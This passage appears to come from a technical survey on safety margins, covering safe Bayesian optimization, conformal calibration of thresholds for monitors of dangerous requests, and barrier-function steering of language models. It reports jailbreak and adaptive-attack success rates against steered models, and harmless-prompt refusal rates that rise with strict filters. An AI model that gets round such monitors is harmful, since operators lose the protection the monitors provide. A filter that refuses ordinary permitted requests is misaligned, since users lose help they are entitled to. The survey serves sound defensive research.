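| True norm, 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
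| Norm entered as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is scaled from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's maximum. The frequentist guarantee applies to each function separately, with δ allowing 1% of runs to be unsafe. With the understated norm, the average rate of unsafe runs is below 1%, but an engineer whose system resembled the worst function would face a risk of 13%.

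With the true norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs, although δ allowed 1%. But the algorithm got stuck at its starting point in almost a third of runs, and doubling the norm raised that to two thirds. An engineer who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just enter a very large number.

These functions were synthetic, with a chosen norm of 10. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms with a constant β have worked well on real robots, but they object to calling such algorithms safe in advance, because an engineer can find a good constant only by trial and error, and some of the trials would be unsafe.

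### Why finite data can't supply B

Noise-free measurements of a function give a lower bound on its norm. The bound is the smallest norm of any function that passes through the measurements, and a computer can calculate it. The measurements give no upper bound, because the true function may have a narrow spike between two of them, which could raise its norm by any amount without changing the data. An underestimated norm makes the margin too small, and Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state the general result that finite data yield only an underestimate.

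Prior knowledge does not help much either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, and found none that could be used to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a number. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) likewise concludes that SafeOpt run with any fixed norm bound B has no formal guarantee in practice.

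In some cases no finite B is correct. With constant deceleration, the robot's clearance is a quadratic function of its speed. Every function in the squared-exponential kernel's space extends to one that approaches zero at extreme inputs, and a quadratic doesn't, so it isn't in the space. Functions in the space can approximate the quadratic as closely as desired over the robot's range of speeds, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves. Wenzel and colleagues call this space rather small and consider that a practical problem.

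The choice of length scale also matters. In another test by Fiedler and colleagues, with a different kernel, the regression used a length scale four times too long. On at least one function, SafeOpt then made unsafe trials in more than 900 of 10,000 runs, even with the valid formula.

### Sharper bounds for the noise

Several recent papers make the band narrower for a given B. Molodchyk and colleagues split the uncertainty into a part due to noise and a part due to unexplored inputs, and multiply only the second part by B. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to correlated noise and noise with heavier tails.

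*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known limit on the sum of the squared measurement errors instead of a probability distribution for the noise, so the noise may be biased or correlated. The paper finds the highest and lowest values that any function consistent with the data and the norm bound could take at a given input. No narrower band is possible under the same assumptions. The band is again a posterior mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but the best noise setting differs from input to input.

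In simulations by Lahr and colleagues with up to 1,000 measurements, the worst-case band was much narrower than the probabilistic one when data were few, but wider when there were more data. The probabilistic bound relies on the tendency of independent errors to cancel out, whereas a worst-case bound has to allow for errors that all point the same way. If the errors are correlated, the shrinking probabilistic band is misleading.

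All these bounds still require B. In the worked example, removing the noise entirely would lower β only from 17.4 to 10.

### Estimating the norm anyway

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to overestimate the norm from data. Their algorithm generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise, averages their norms, and adds an allowance for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The bound is valid only if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this condition can fail when the true norm is very large and measurements are few, which is also when an underestimate is most dangerous.

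A later version of the method, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the average with the scenario approach. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest that remains. If the true norm is another independent draw from the same distribution, the scenario bound limits the chance that it exceeds this value. The experiments allowed a 10% chance of underestimating the norm and a 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons. The guaranteed probability of safety was therefore about 89%, and this guarantee held with 99% confidence.

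In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. But the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions the algorithm generates, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other kinds of systems. The method also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to being able to sample from nature's distribution of functions, and that it essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting. The engineer therefore has to trust a prior over functions instead of guessing B.

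Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest curve through the points each time. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, these norms approach the true one at a rate whose form is known, so they fit a curve to the norms and extrapolate the limit. The method needs noise-free measurements at inputs that are all safe to try, and it excludes the squared-exponential kernel. It suits an engineer who wants a fast approximation of a controller that already exists in software, since that controller's output can be computed exactly and without risk. It can't be used for a safeguard while the safe inputs are still being identified.

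### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO, relies on a Lipschitz bound L for f and a limit E on the size of the measurement errors. If a trial at x gave the measurement y, another input x′ is safe whenever

y − E − L |x − x′| ≥ the safety limit.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L |x − x′|, so the true value at x′ is at least y − E − L |x − x′|. This guarantee is worst-case, with no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe input to try next, so β becomes a tuning parameter, and a poor value can only slow the search.

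For the robot, the engineer can derive L from physics, because the slope of the stopping distance is the speed divided by the deceleration. If the deceleration is at least 1.5 metres per second squared, each additional metre per second reduces clearance by at most 100 centimetres, for speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. If the measurement error also never exceeds 4 centimetres, the single test guarantees at least 26 centimetres of clearance at 1 metre per second, so LoSBO permits speeds up to 1.26 metres per second. This is close to the limit with β = 3, but the engineer can justify every number used to derive it.

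On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the true norm. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it wouldn't on some unusual functions. It also needs a grid of inputs, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions, but they offer a variant that doesn't need a grid.

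Tokmak and colleagues (2025) object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and data alone can't establish either. The argument for L is that engineers know what it means. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether that is possible for their system. In their experiments on synthetic functions, they set L to the true function's steepest slope plus 10%, which can't be done when the function is unknown.

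## How do conformal prediction and risk control set a threshold?

Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable. It doesn't require a limit on the model's error, as robust control does, or a norm or a slope, as a Gaussian-process bound does. In its basic form, its guarantee holds on average, not in the worst case. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s.

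### The rank argument

If the n calibration scores and the score of a new dangerous request are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking any given rank among all n + 1 scores.

The operator puts the threshold at the kth-lowest calibration score, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score at or above it. It then misses k − 1 of the calibration requests. It misses the new request exactly when that request is among the k lowest of all n + 1, so

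P(miss) = k/(n + 1).

To keep this probability at or below a target α, the operator rounds α(n + 1) down to a whole number k. With 500 requests and a target of 1%, α(n + 1) is 5.01, so k is 5 and the threshold catches 496 of the 500. Tied scores can only lower the chance of a miss. Without ties, rounding down puts that chance below the target by less than 1/(n + 1), or 0.2 percentage points here, so the threshold is only slightly stricter than the target requires.

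This method is called split conformal prediction because the operator trains the model on one part of the data and calibrates on another. The separation must be strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their textbook that the guarantee fails if someone compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes, but it retrains the model for every possible answer to every new case, which is infeasible for a large classifier.

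The same argument also gives margins in metres. Suppose an engineer fits a model of the delivery robot's brakes, then runs 99 more test stops and records how far each one overran the predicted distance. The next overrun is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th-smallest recorded overrun. If the engineer adds that recorded overrun to every predicted stopping distance as a margin, the margin will be too small for one stop in twenty, on average. A bad model leads to large overruns and so a wide margin, but the 5% still holds.

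If the model's accuracy varies with speed, a single margin is wider than necessary at speeds where the model is accurate. The engineer can instead divide each overrun by the Gaussian process's standard deviation at that speed and use the 95th-smallest ratio as the factor β. This β comes from counting and doesn't require a norm. But it covers one new stop drawn the same way as the test stops, whereas SafeOpt requires a band that holds at every input. SafeOpt also picks each input based on earlier results, which breaks exchangeability.

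### From misses to losses

A miss rate counts all misses alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the count with a loss, a number no greater than B that measures how badly the system does on one case. They accept a threshold if

(n/(n + 1)) × observed risk + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where the observed risk is the average loss over the n calibration cases, and they choose the most lenient threshold that passes. If a miss costs 1 and a catch costs 0, then B is 1. Four misses in 500 give (4 + 1)/501, which passes at 1%, and five give 6/501, which doesn't. For this loss the rule is the same as split conformal prediction.

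Other losses can account for severity. An operator could count a missed pathogen recipe as 1 and a missed insult as 0.01. With 500 calibration requests and a target of 0.01, the losses from missed requests may total at most 4.01, so missing two recipes and 200 insults would be acceptable. Someone has to choose the weights, and whether this trade is sensible depends on them. The loss also needs a known maximum, which rules out the number of people harmed unless someone can cap it.

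The extra term accounts for the loss of the new case, which the operator doesn't know. If the operator did know this loss at every threshold, they could choose the most lenient threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases was at most α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. In reality, the operator assumes the new loss is the worst value, B, which can only make the chosen threshold stricter. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected loss remains at or below α.

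In one of the paper's tests, the task was to mark the pixels of an image that show a polyp in the gut, missing at most 10% of them on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the average share missed was 9.87%, so the rule wasted very little. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, which means that many of the individual splits went over 10%. (Part of this spread comes from the limited number of test images.)

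### Confidence in one calibration set

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses an upper confidence bound to obtain a high-confidence guarantee. For each threshold, the operator computes a bound from the calibration data that is at least as large as the true miss rate for 95% of the calibration sets that could have been drawn. The operator then picks the most lenient threshold at which the bound is at most 1%, provided it is also at most 1% at every stricter threshold.

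The thresholds are ordered from strict to lenient, so the rule can check hundreds of them on the same data without the correction normally needed for the chance that one of the bounds is too low by luck. At the borderline threshold, the true miss rate is exactly 1%. The rule can choose a more lenient threshold only if the bound at the borderline is too low, which happens for at most 5% of calibration sets.

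For losses of 0 or 1, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing as few misses as were observed. If the true miss rate were 1%, 500 independent requests would produce no misses with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, and exactly one miss with probability 3.3%. The total of 4.0% is below 5%, so the operator can accept one miss, but not two, which would raise the total to 12%.

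| Misses among 500 | Average miss rate on new requests | 95% upper bound | Chance that the true miss rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 1.25% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 1.54% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.00% | 1.82% | 44% |
| 5 | 1.20% | 2.09% | 62% |

The rules for the average guarantee (four misses) and for 95% confidence (one miss) differ only in strictness. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that an operator can get the high-confidence guarantee by running split conformal prediction with a lower target, here 0.4%. The difference between the two targets shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. With 5,000 dangerous requests, the average guarantee would allow 49 misses and the high-confidence guarantee 38.

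Graded losses need a different bound, because their sum doesn't follow a binomial distribution. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1. It combines two limits on the probability that an average loss as low as the observed one, r, would arise by luck if the true risk were α. The first limit is

exp(−n [ r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α)) ]),

and the second is e (about 2.72) times the binomial probability that Clopper–Pearson uses, with the total loss rounded up to a whole number. The operator may use whichever is smaller. For one miss in 500 the limits are 9.0% and 10.8%, both above 5%, so this bound accepts only a threshold with no misses at all. Schirmer and colleagues use it for monitors whose losses are 0 or 1, where Clopper–Pearson would be somewhat less strict.

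The choice of bound matters most for low targets. The simplest textbook bound, also due to Hoeffding, adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed risk, where δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. For 500 requests and a δ of 5%, it adds 5.5 percentage points, so even a calibration set with no misses would fail a 1% target. The operator would need about 15,000 dangerous requests with no misses to meet it.

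### Too few dangerous examples

If the monitor catches all n dangerous calibration requests, the observed risk is zero and the average guarantee requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. The operator therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 dangerous examples, which is 99 for a 1% target. With 98 examples, no threshold passes, and the rule falls back on its strictest setting, which blocks every request.

A better classifier doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Even if all 98 dangerous examples score far above every harmless request, exchangeability alone gives a 1/99 probability, slightly more than 1%, that the next dangerous one will score lower than all of them. The high-confidence guarantee requires about three times as many examples, because 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 5%.

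| Target miss rate | Fewest dangerous examples, average guarantee | Fewest dangerous examples, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The scenario approach also gave 299 for one design parameter, for the same reason. All these minimums assume that the monitor makes no mistakes on the calibration set. An operator with exactly 99 examples has to set the threshold at the lowest dangerous score, so a single odd example can cause many false alarms. With 500 examples, the operator can ignore the four lowest scores and still keep the average guarantee.

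A low target miss rate per request can still allow a high chance of at least one miss in a day. If cases are independent and the target miss rate is α, the chance of catching all of the next m dangerous requests is at least (1 − α)ᵐ. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance approaches this bound as the calibration set grows. With a 1% target and 100 dangerous requests a day, the chance of a day without a miss could be as low as 37%. For the bound to guarantee a 99% chance, the operator would have to lower the target to about 0.01%, which requires at least 9,950 dangerous examples for calibration.

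### When stricter settings aren't always safer

A stricter threshold never raises the miss rate, but it can raise other losses. If wrongly refusing a first-aid question does harm, making a chatbot's filter stricter lowers total harm at first and then raises it. The share of alarms that are false can also rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose three requests score 9, 8 and 7, and only the one scoring 9 is harmless. A threshold of 9 flags only that request, so every alarm is false. The stricter threshold of 7 flags all three, so one alarm in three is false.

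The 2022 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that for such losses the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B, whatever the target. This can happen because the rule may select a setting that did well on the sample by chance. Suppose an operator tries 1,000 settings of a safeguard on 100 cases, every setting fails 5% of the time, and failures at different settings are independent. Each setting has a 0.6% chance of showing no failures, so about six of the 1,000 will show none, and the rule will accept one of them for a 1% target even though its true failure rate is 5%. This can't happen with misses when the settings are thresholds on a single score, because a lenient threshold misses everything that a strict one misses.

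One remedy is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. The new loss can't rise as settings become stricter, so the original guarantee applies. But if the strictest setting does a lot of harm, as with the first-aid questions, that harm now counts against every setting, and none may pass. A variant applies the same correction to the average loss instead of to each case. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this avoids inflating the loss case by case, but the guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

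*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) relies instead on stability. If adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting, the expected loss can exceed the target only slightly. For smooth losses whose average crosses the target once and steeply, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of calibration cases. Without such conditions, it shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The general formula, which assumes independent cases and one setting with zero loss, allows an excess of about 10.5 percentage points for 500 cases and 101 candidate settings. Reducing that to one point would take nearly 70,000 cases.

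*Learn Then Test* (2021) provides a high-confidence guarantee for losses of any shape and for safeguards with several settings to adjust at once. For each candidate setting, the operator uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true risk is above α. The operator may use any setting for which the test rejects this hypothesis after a correction for the number of tests.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidate settings. A setting with a true miss rate of 1% has a 0.66% chance of missing none of 500 dangerous requests, so with that many requests the operator can test at most seven settings. Testing 20 settings requires at least 597 requests, even for a setting that misses none. Alternatively, the operator can fix the order of testing in advance, from the setting that seems safest to the most lenient, and stop at the first failure. Each test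 can then use the full 5%, but a poorly chosen order can end the search too early.

### Calibrating on dangerous cases alone

All these examples calibrate on dangerous requests. If the operator instead calibrated on ordinary traffic and counted any wrong decision as an error, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong only on the dangerous requests, which are one in 100,000. It would therefore meet a 1% error target without catching any of them.

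Statisticians call the alternative class-conditional or label-conditional calibration. To bound the miss rate, the operator applies the rule to only the dangerous cases, and n is the number of those cases. To bound the false-alarm rate, the operator uses only the harmless ones. This is valid because if all the cases are exchangeable, the dangerous ones are exchangeable among themselves. The operator would have to label 50 million requests to find 500 dangerous ones, and n for the miss rate would then be 500.

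The guarantee holds however common dangerous requests are. If their number doubles but they are of the same kinds, the miss rate stays the same and the number of misses doubles. But the guarantee does depend on how the operator found the examples. If reviewers look only at requests that an earlier version of the classifier flagged, the calibration set will leave out the dangerous requests that version missed. Those requests probably score low on the new version too, so the threshold will be too lenient.

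A monitor that reads a long conversation makes a decision at every turn, but the design that Schirmer and colleagues use needs no correction for these repeated looks. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the danger score crosses a fixed threshold, so it misses a dangerous conversation only if the highest score stays below the threshold. The operator can therefore rank conversations by their highest scores, with one number for each. The cases in the calibration set must then be whole conversations, so 500 dangerous turns from ten conversations would count as only ten cases.

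### What an average can hide

A monitor that misses 1% of all dangerous requests can miss a much larger share of some kinds. Suppose 450 of the 500 calibration requests are in English and 50 are in Welsh, and the monitor's four misses are all in Welsh. The threshold passes the average test at 1%, although the monitor missed 8% of the Welsh requests. The overall guarantee therefore offers little assurance for requests in Welsh.

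The operator can calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The groups may depend on the request, on its label or on both, but the operator must define them without looking at the calibration data. Each group then needs its own 99 examples for a 1% target. The Welsh group has only 50, so the monitor would have to block every request in Welsh. Ten languages and five types of weapon make 50 groups, which need at least 4,950 dangerous examples for the average guarantee and 14,950 for 95% confidence in each group.

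In a two-stage monitor, such as the one Anthropic built, the second stage scores only the requests that the first stage flagged. Dangerous requests in this selected group may score quite differently from dangerous requests in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a guarantee for selected cases requires calibration on cases that passed the same selection. The second stage's threshold should therefore be calibrated on dangerous examples that the first stage flagged. An overall miss rate must also include the dangerous examples that the first stage missed.

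Ideally, the miss rate would be at most 1% for each individual dangerous request, whatever its wording. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions if every specific input has zero probability of recurring.

Suppose x is any request, even a harmless one, and a second world is identical to the real one except that one dangerous request in a million is an exact copy of x. A calibration set of 500 dangerous requests contains a copy with a probability of at most 0.05%, so the operator can almost never tell the two worlds apart. In the second world x is dangerous, so the monitor must raise an alarm on it at least 99% of the time. It must therefore raise an alarm on x nearly as often in the real world. The copies can be made as rare as one likes, which shrinks the gap between the two alarm rates to zero, so the 99% minimum applies in the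 real world too. Since x could be any request, the monitor must raise an alarm on at least 99% of all requests.

A request can recur because text is made of discrete symbols, but few long requests do, so calibrating on each one separately is infeasible. We can instead assume that similar requests get similar scores or carry similar risks. This is another smoothness assumption, like the Lipschitz bound in robust control.

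A less ambitious aim is a miss rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 5% of dangerous requests, including groups nobody has thought of. The operator can achieve this by setting the overall target to 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 1%. This takes at least 1,999 dangerous examples and a far stricter threshold. For numerical predictions with continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude approach when the model already fits the data well. Calibrating 20 known groups of equal size would take about as many examples, 1,980, but each group could have its own threshold, and only the groups on which the classifier is least accurate would need a strict one.

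## Can control-style margins be applied to language models?

A barrier filter needs a state, a function that is negative wherever harm occurs, and a bound on how far the real next state can fall short of the predicted one. For the delivery robot, the state is its position and speed, the function measures its spare distance to the wall, and the bound comes from the weakest its brakes can be. If a language model only sends commands to a robot, an engineer can keep all three and let the filter override unsafe commands before they reach the motors, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. If the text itself is the danger, someone has to decide what the state, function and bound should be. Tool calls, such as purchases, are an intermediate case because their effects can often be measured.

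### A robot that sees only pictures

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) plans robot movements from camera images, without access to the robot's position. One neural network compresses each image into a compact list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the world model, predicts how an action will change that state. Because no law of physics limits the prediction error, Nath and colleagues measure it on held-out data. A third network estimates the shape of the likely error around each state, and conformal prediction sets its size. A tube-based controller then keeps every latent state these errors could produce outside a forbidden region.

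Nath and colleagues limit the chance of failure over a plan of T steps to δ by allowing each step a chance of δ/T. A 5% limit over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions. They prove that the latent state then stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with the calibration errors, even though the planner chooses the actions that lead to them. They support this assumption by calibrating on varied starts and goals and keeping the tube within the region that the calibration data cover. The proof also assumes that the tube is wide enough for the errors along the real path, although the planner calculates the tube from the planned path.

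This probability doesn't cover collisions. A classifier trained on simulator-labelled images defines the forbidden region, and its separately calibrated threshold wrongly accepts roughly a share δ of forbidden images. The robot can therefore stay inside its tube and still enter a forbidden place that the classifier accepts, and the theorem doesn't account for this error.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. It kept to the limit in 94% of runs with tubes, and in 25% to 31% when the planner had the same constraint but no tubes. When two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, the figures were 100% with tubes and 69% to 78% without them. Each task had 35 test conditions, and 35 runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of 8%.

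### Filtering text one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, proposed a barrier filter that acts on each token. In the fuller version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the text so far and the goal is to keep it positive in tone. The barrier function is an existing sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative".

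The filter permits a token only if the barrier value of the extended text is at least a fixed fraction of the current text's value. This is the barrier condition with an uncertainty margin of zero. No margin is needed for prediction error because adding a known token to a known text has only one possible result. If the starting text has a positive value and at least one token passes at every step, every later text has a value of at least zero.

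Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter with Llama 3 8B on 50 openings from Reddit, chosen because the classifier didn't rate the unfiltered model's continuations as positive. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated how positive the results were, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.24 without the filter and 0.35 to 0.39 with required shares between 0 and 0.8. The filter had kept the text positive by the classifier's criterion throughout, so these modest ratings suggest that GPT-5-mini's criterion is rather different. With a share of 1, which forbids any fall in the barrier value, the average rose to 0.66, but the filter rejected about 10,500 candidate tokens per text, and one sample ended in a string of hashtags.

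The classifier learned from complete texts, so it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". It can also block a sentence that begins badly but ends well, such as one that calls someone clumsy and then praises their aspirations. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried generating three tokens at a time and testing only the result. Another remedy, described in *RBCBF*, is to return to an earlier point in the text and continue differently. A program can discard a draft that nobody has read, but it often can't take back a payment, and a robot can't undo a movement it has already made.

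### Steering the hidden state

Other methods act on the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a system whose tokens change continuously as they pass through the layers. A controller steers only the first token. The paper proves that nearly any smooth toxicity score then works as a barrier function, for almost every choice of the model's attention weights. The main condition is that the score must respond to small changes in the last token, except well inside the safe set. The proof would work equally well for a smooth score unrelated to toxicity. The paper contains no experiments and doesn't design the controller.

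*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) adds an uncertainty margin to this idealised model. Its filter needs a smooth score, so it may have to use a smooth copy of the real classifier. If the copy's score never differs from the original's by more than η, a margin of ε on the copy guarantees a margin of at least ε − η on the original. This bounds the difference between the two classifiers, but not how far either one is from measuring actual toxicity.

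Singh and colleagues ran 150 simulations of a two-token transformer with a required margin of 0.1. The median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a barrier filter with no margin. Two runs violated the margin, which the theorem rules out for a controller that acts continuously. They suspect that the simulation's discrete time steps caused the violations. They state that their guarantees apply to the idealised model and its score, not to a deployed language model.

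In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) steer real language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took 320 harmful behaviours from the public HarmBench collection, applied nine kinds of attack, and recorded the hidden state at every token of the answers. If an answer was unsafe as a whole, they labelled all of its hidden states unsafe, including those of any harmless opening words. They then trained a small neural network to learn a function b that should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.

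When b is negative during generation, the method alters the hidden state. It picks the change u closest to the one the model was about to make, subject to

∇b(h) · u ≥ −α b(h),

where h is the hidden state, ∇b(h) is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α is the steering strength. With several learned barriers, it first merges them into a smooth approximation of their minimum. Training pushes unsafe states some way below zero, but in use the filter acts at exactly zero, so it has no uncertainty margin.

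Tran and colleagues prove that the altered change satisfies this condition, and that b therefore recovers, as long as a simple one-step approximation describes how the hidden state moves. At the strength they use in their main tests, α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that a negative b moves at least 1% closer to zero with each token. Halving it could therefore take 69 tokens, and the theorem does not limit what the model writes in the meantime.

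The measured effect is much larger than the theorem requires. The tests used 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data, and an automated classifier judged the answers. Each cell gives the percentage without and then with steering:

| Model | Success of the nine known attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
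| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The barrier had been trained on the nine known attacks but not on the adaptive one, which is optimised against defended models. SaP, an earlier method with linear boundaries, let through 63% to 76% of the adaptive attacks. On Gemma, a cruder method that removes one fixed direction from the hidden state let through 32%, fewer than BarrierSteer did, but the maths score fell to 49.5%.

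Tran and colleagues say the models kept their abilities, which is fair for three of the four, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half of its maths score. Raising α to 1 on that model cut the adaptive attack's success to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, approaching the effect of a block-all threshold. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 56% to 38%.

### Judging text by its consequences

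Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by what happens after the text. They use a failure margin that a computer can measure in the world. For a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart, and for a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a state is the smallest failure margin that would ever occur if the agent did its best to stay safe from then on:

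V(state) = max over policies of (min over time of the failure margin).

If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable, as it was for the delivery robot at full speed 80 centimetres from the wall. A filter with the exact V would step in only when an action would make failure unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator). They train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, both to estimate the value of each action and to supply a fallback. The main agent's action goes ahead if its estimated value is above zero; otherwise the fallback replaces it.

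In a driving simulation described to the models in text, the trained guardrail drove safely to the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training succeeded in 40% and failed in 59%.

It was less reliable as a monitor, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues say it missed the rest because it overestimates what the fallback can do. A threshold above zero would add an uncertainty margin for this error, and an operator could choose that threshold from calibration runs.

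They also compared their guardrail with a monitor that could only stop the car. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because each simulation ended when it raised an alarm, and a real car at speed can't just stop acting. Adding a fallback didn't help much because the monitor had learned to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, so its alarms often came too late for any fallback to work.

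In the shopping task, the guardrail kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, the same as GPT-4o without training. In a third task it advised a simulated driver, whose failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate fell from 68% to 57%. The guardrail was given the right manoeuvre in this task and only had to word the advice.

These results are all empirical. The theory applies to the exact V, and nothing bounds the gap between V and the learned estimate. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open problem for many kinds of agent.

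### When the safe set is a classifier

The delivery robot's engineer can measure the distance to the wall, so only the braking is uncertain. In methods that steer a language model's tone or toxicity, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable text is also uncertain, because a classifier has to estimate it. If the classifier rates 5% of harmful answers as safe, perfect control of its score still lets those answers through. Steering may even make them more common, because it pushes the model towards whatever the classifier rates as safe.

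The current version of *BarrierSteer* makes its guarantees conditional on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property, whereas an earlier abstract called for "rigorous theoretical guarantees". The same condition applies to *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, which uses a neural barrier function to claim invariant safety for whole conversations. Miyaoka and Inoue compare the difficulty of designing a good barrier function to that of building a good reward model for training. In their view, the filter's advantage is that an operator can switch it off or replace it without retraining the language model.

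Pandya and colleagues have a better answer where outcomes can be measured, because a budget defines the safe set exactly. Their answer doesn't extend to every danger, since nobody has a simulator that shows, for example, what a stranger will do with instructions for growing a pathogen.

The error bound is harder to replace. Brakes have a weakest plausible force, but a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) lets the operator start steering while the learned value is still above zero. This leaves room for a margin, but the operator still needs to know how large the error in that value can be.

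Gaussian-process bands are unlikely to work for language models, because hidden states have too many dimensions. The text description in the driving task alone becomes 370 × 1,024 numbers, or about 379,000. Even if a state had just 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random states would be about 45 units apart. Under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1, the function's values at those states would have a correlation of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A measurement at one state would therefore reveal almost nothing about the other, and the band there would stay about as wide as it was before any data, whatever the factor β.

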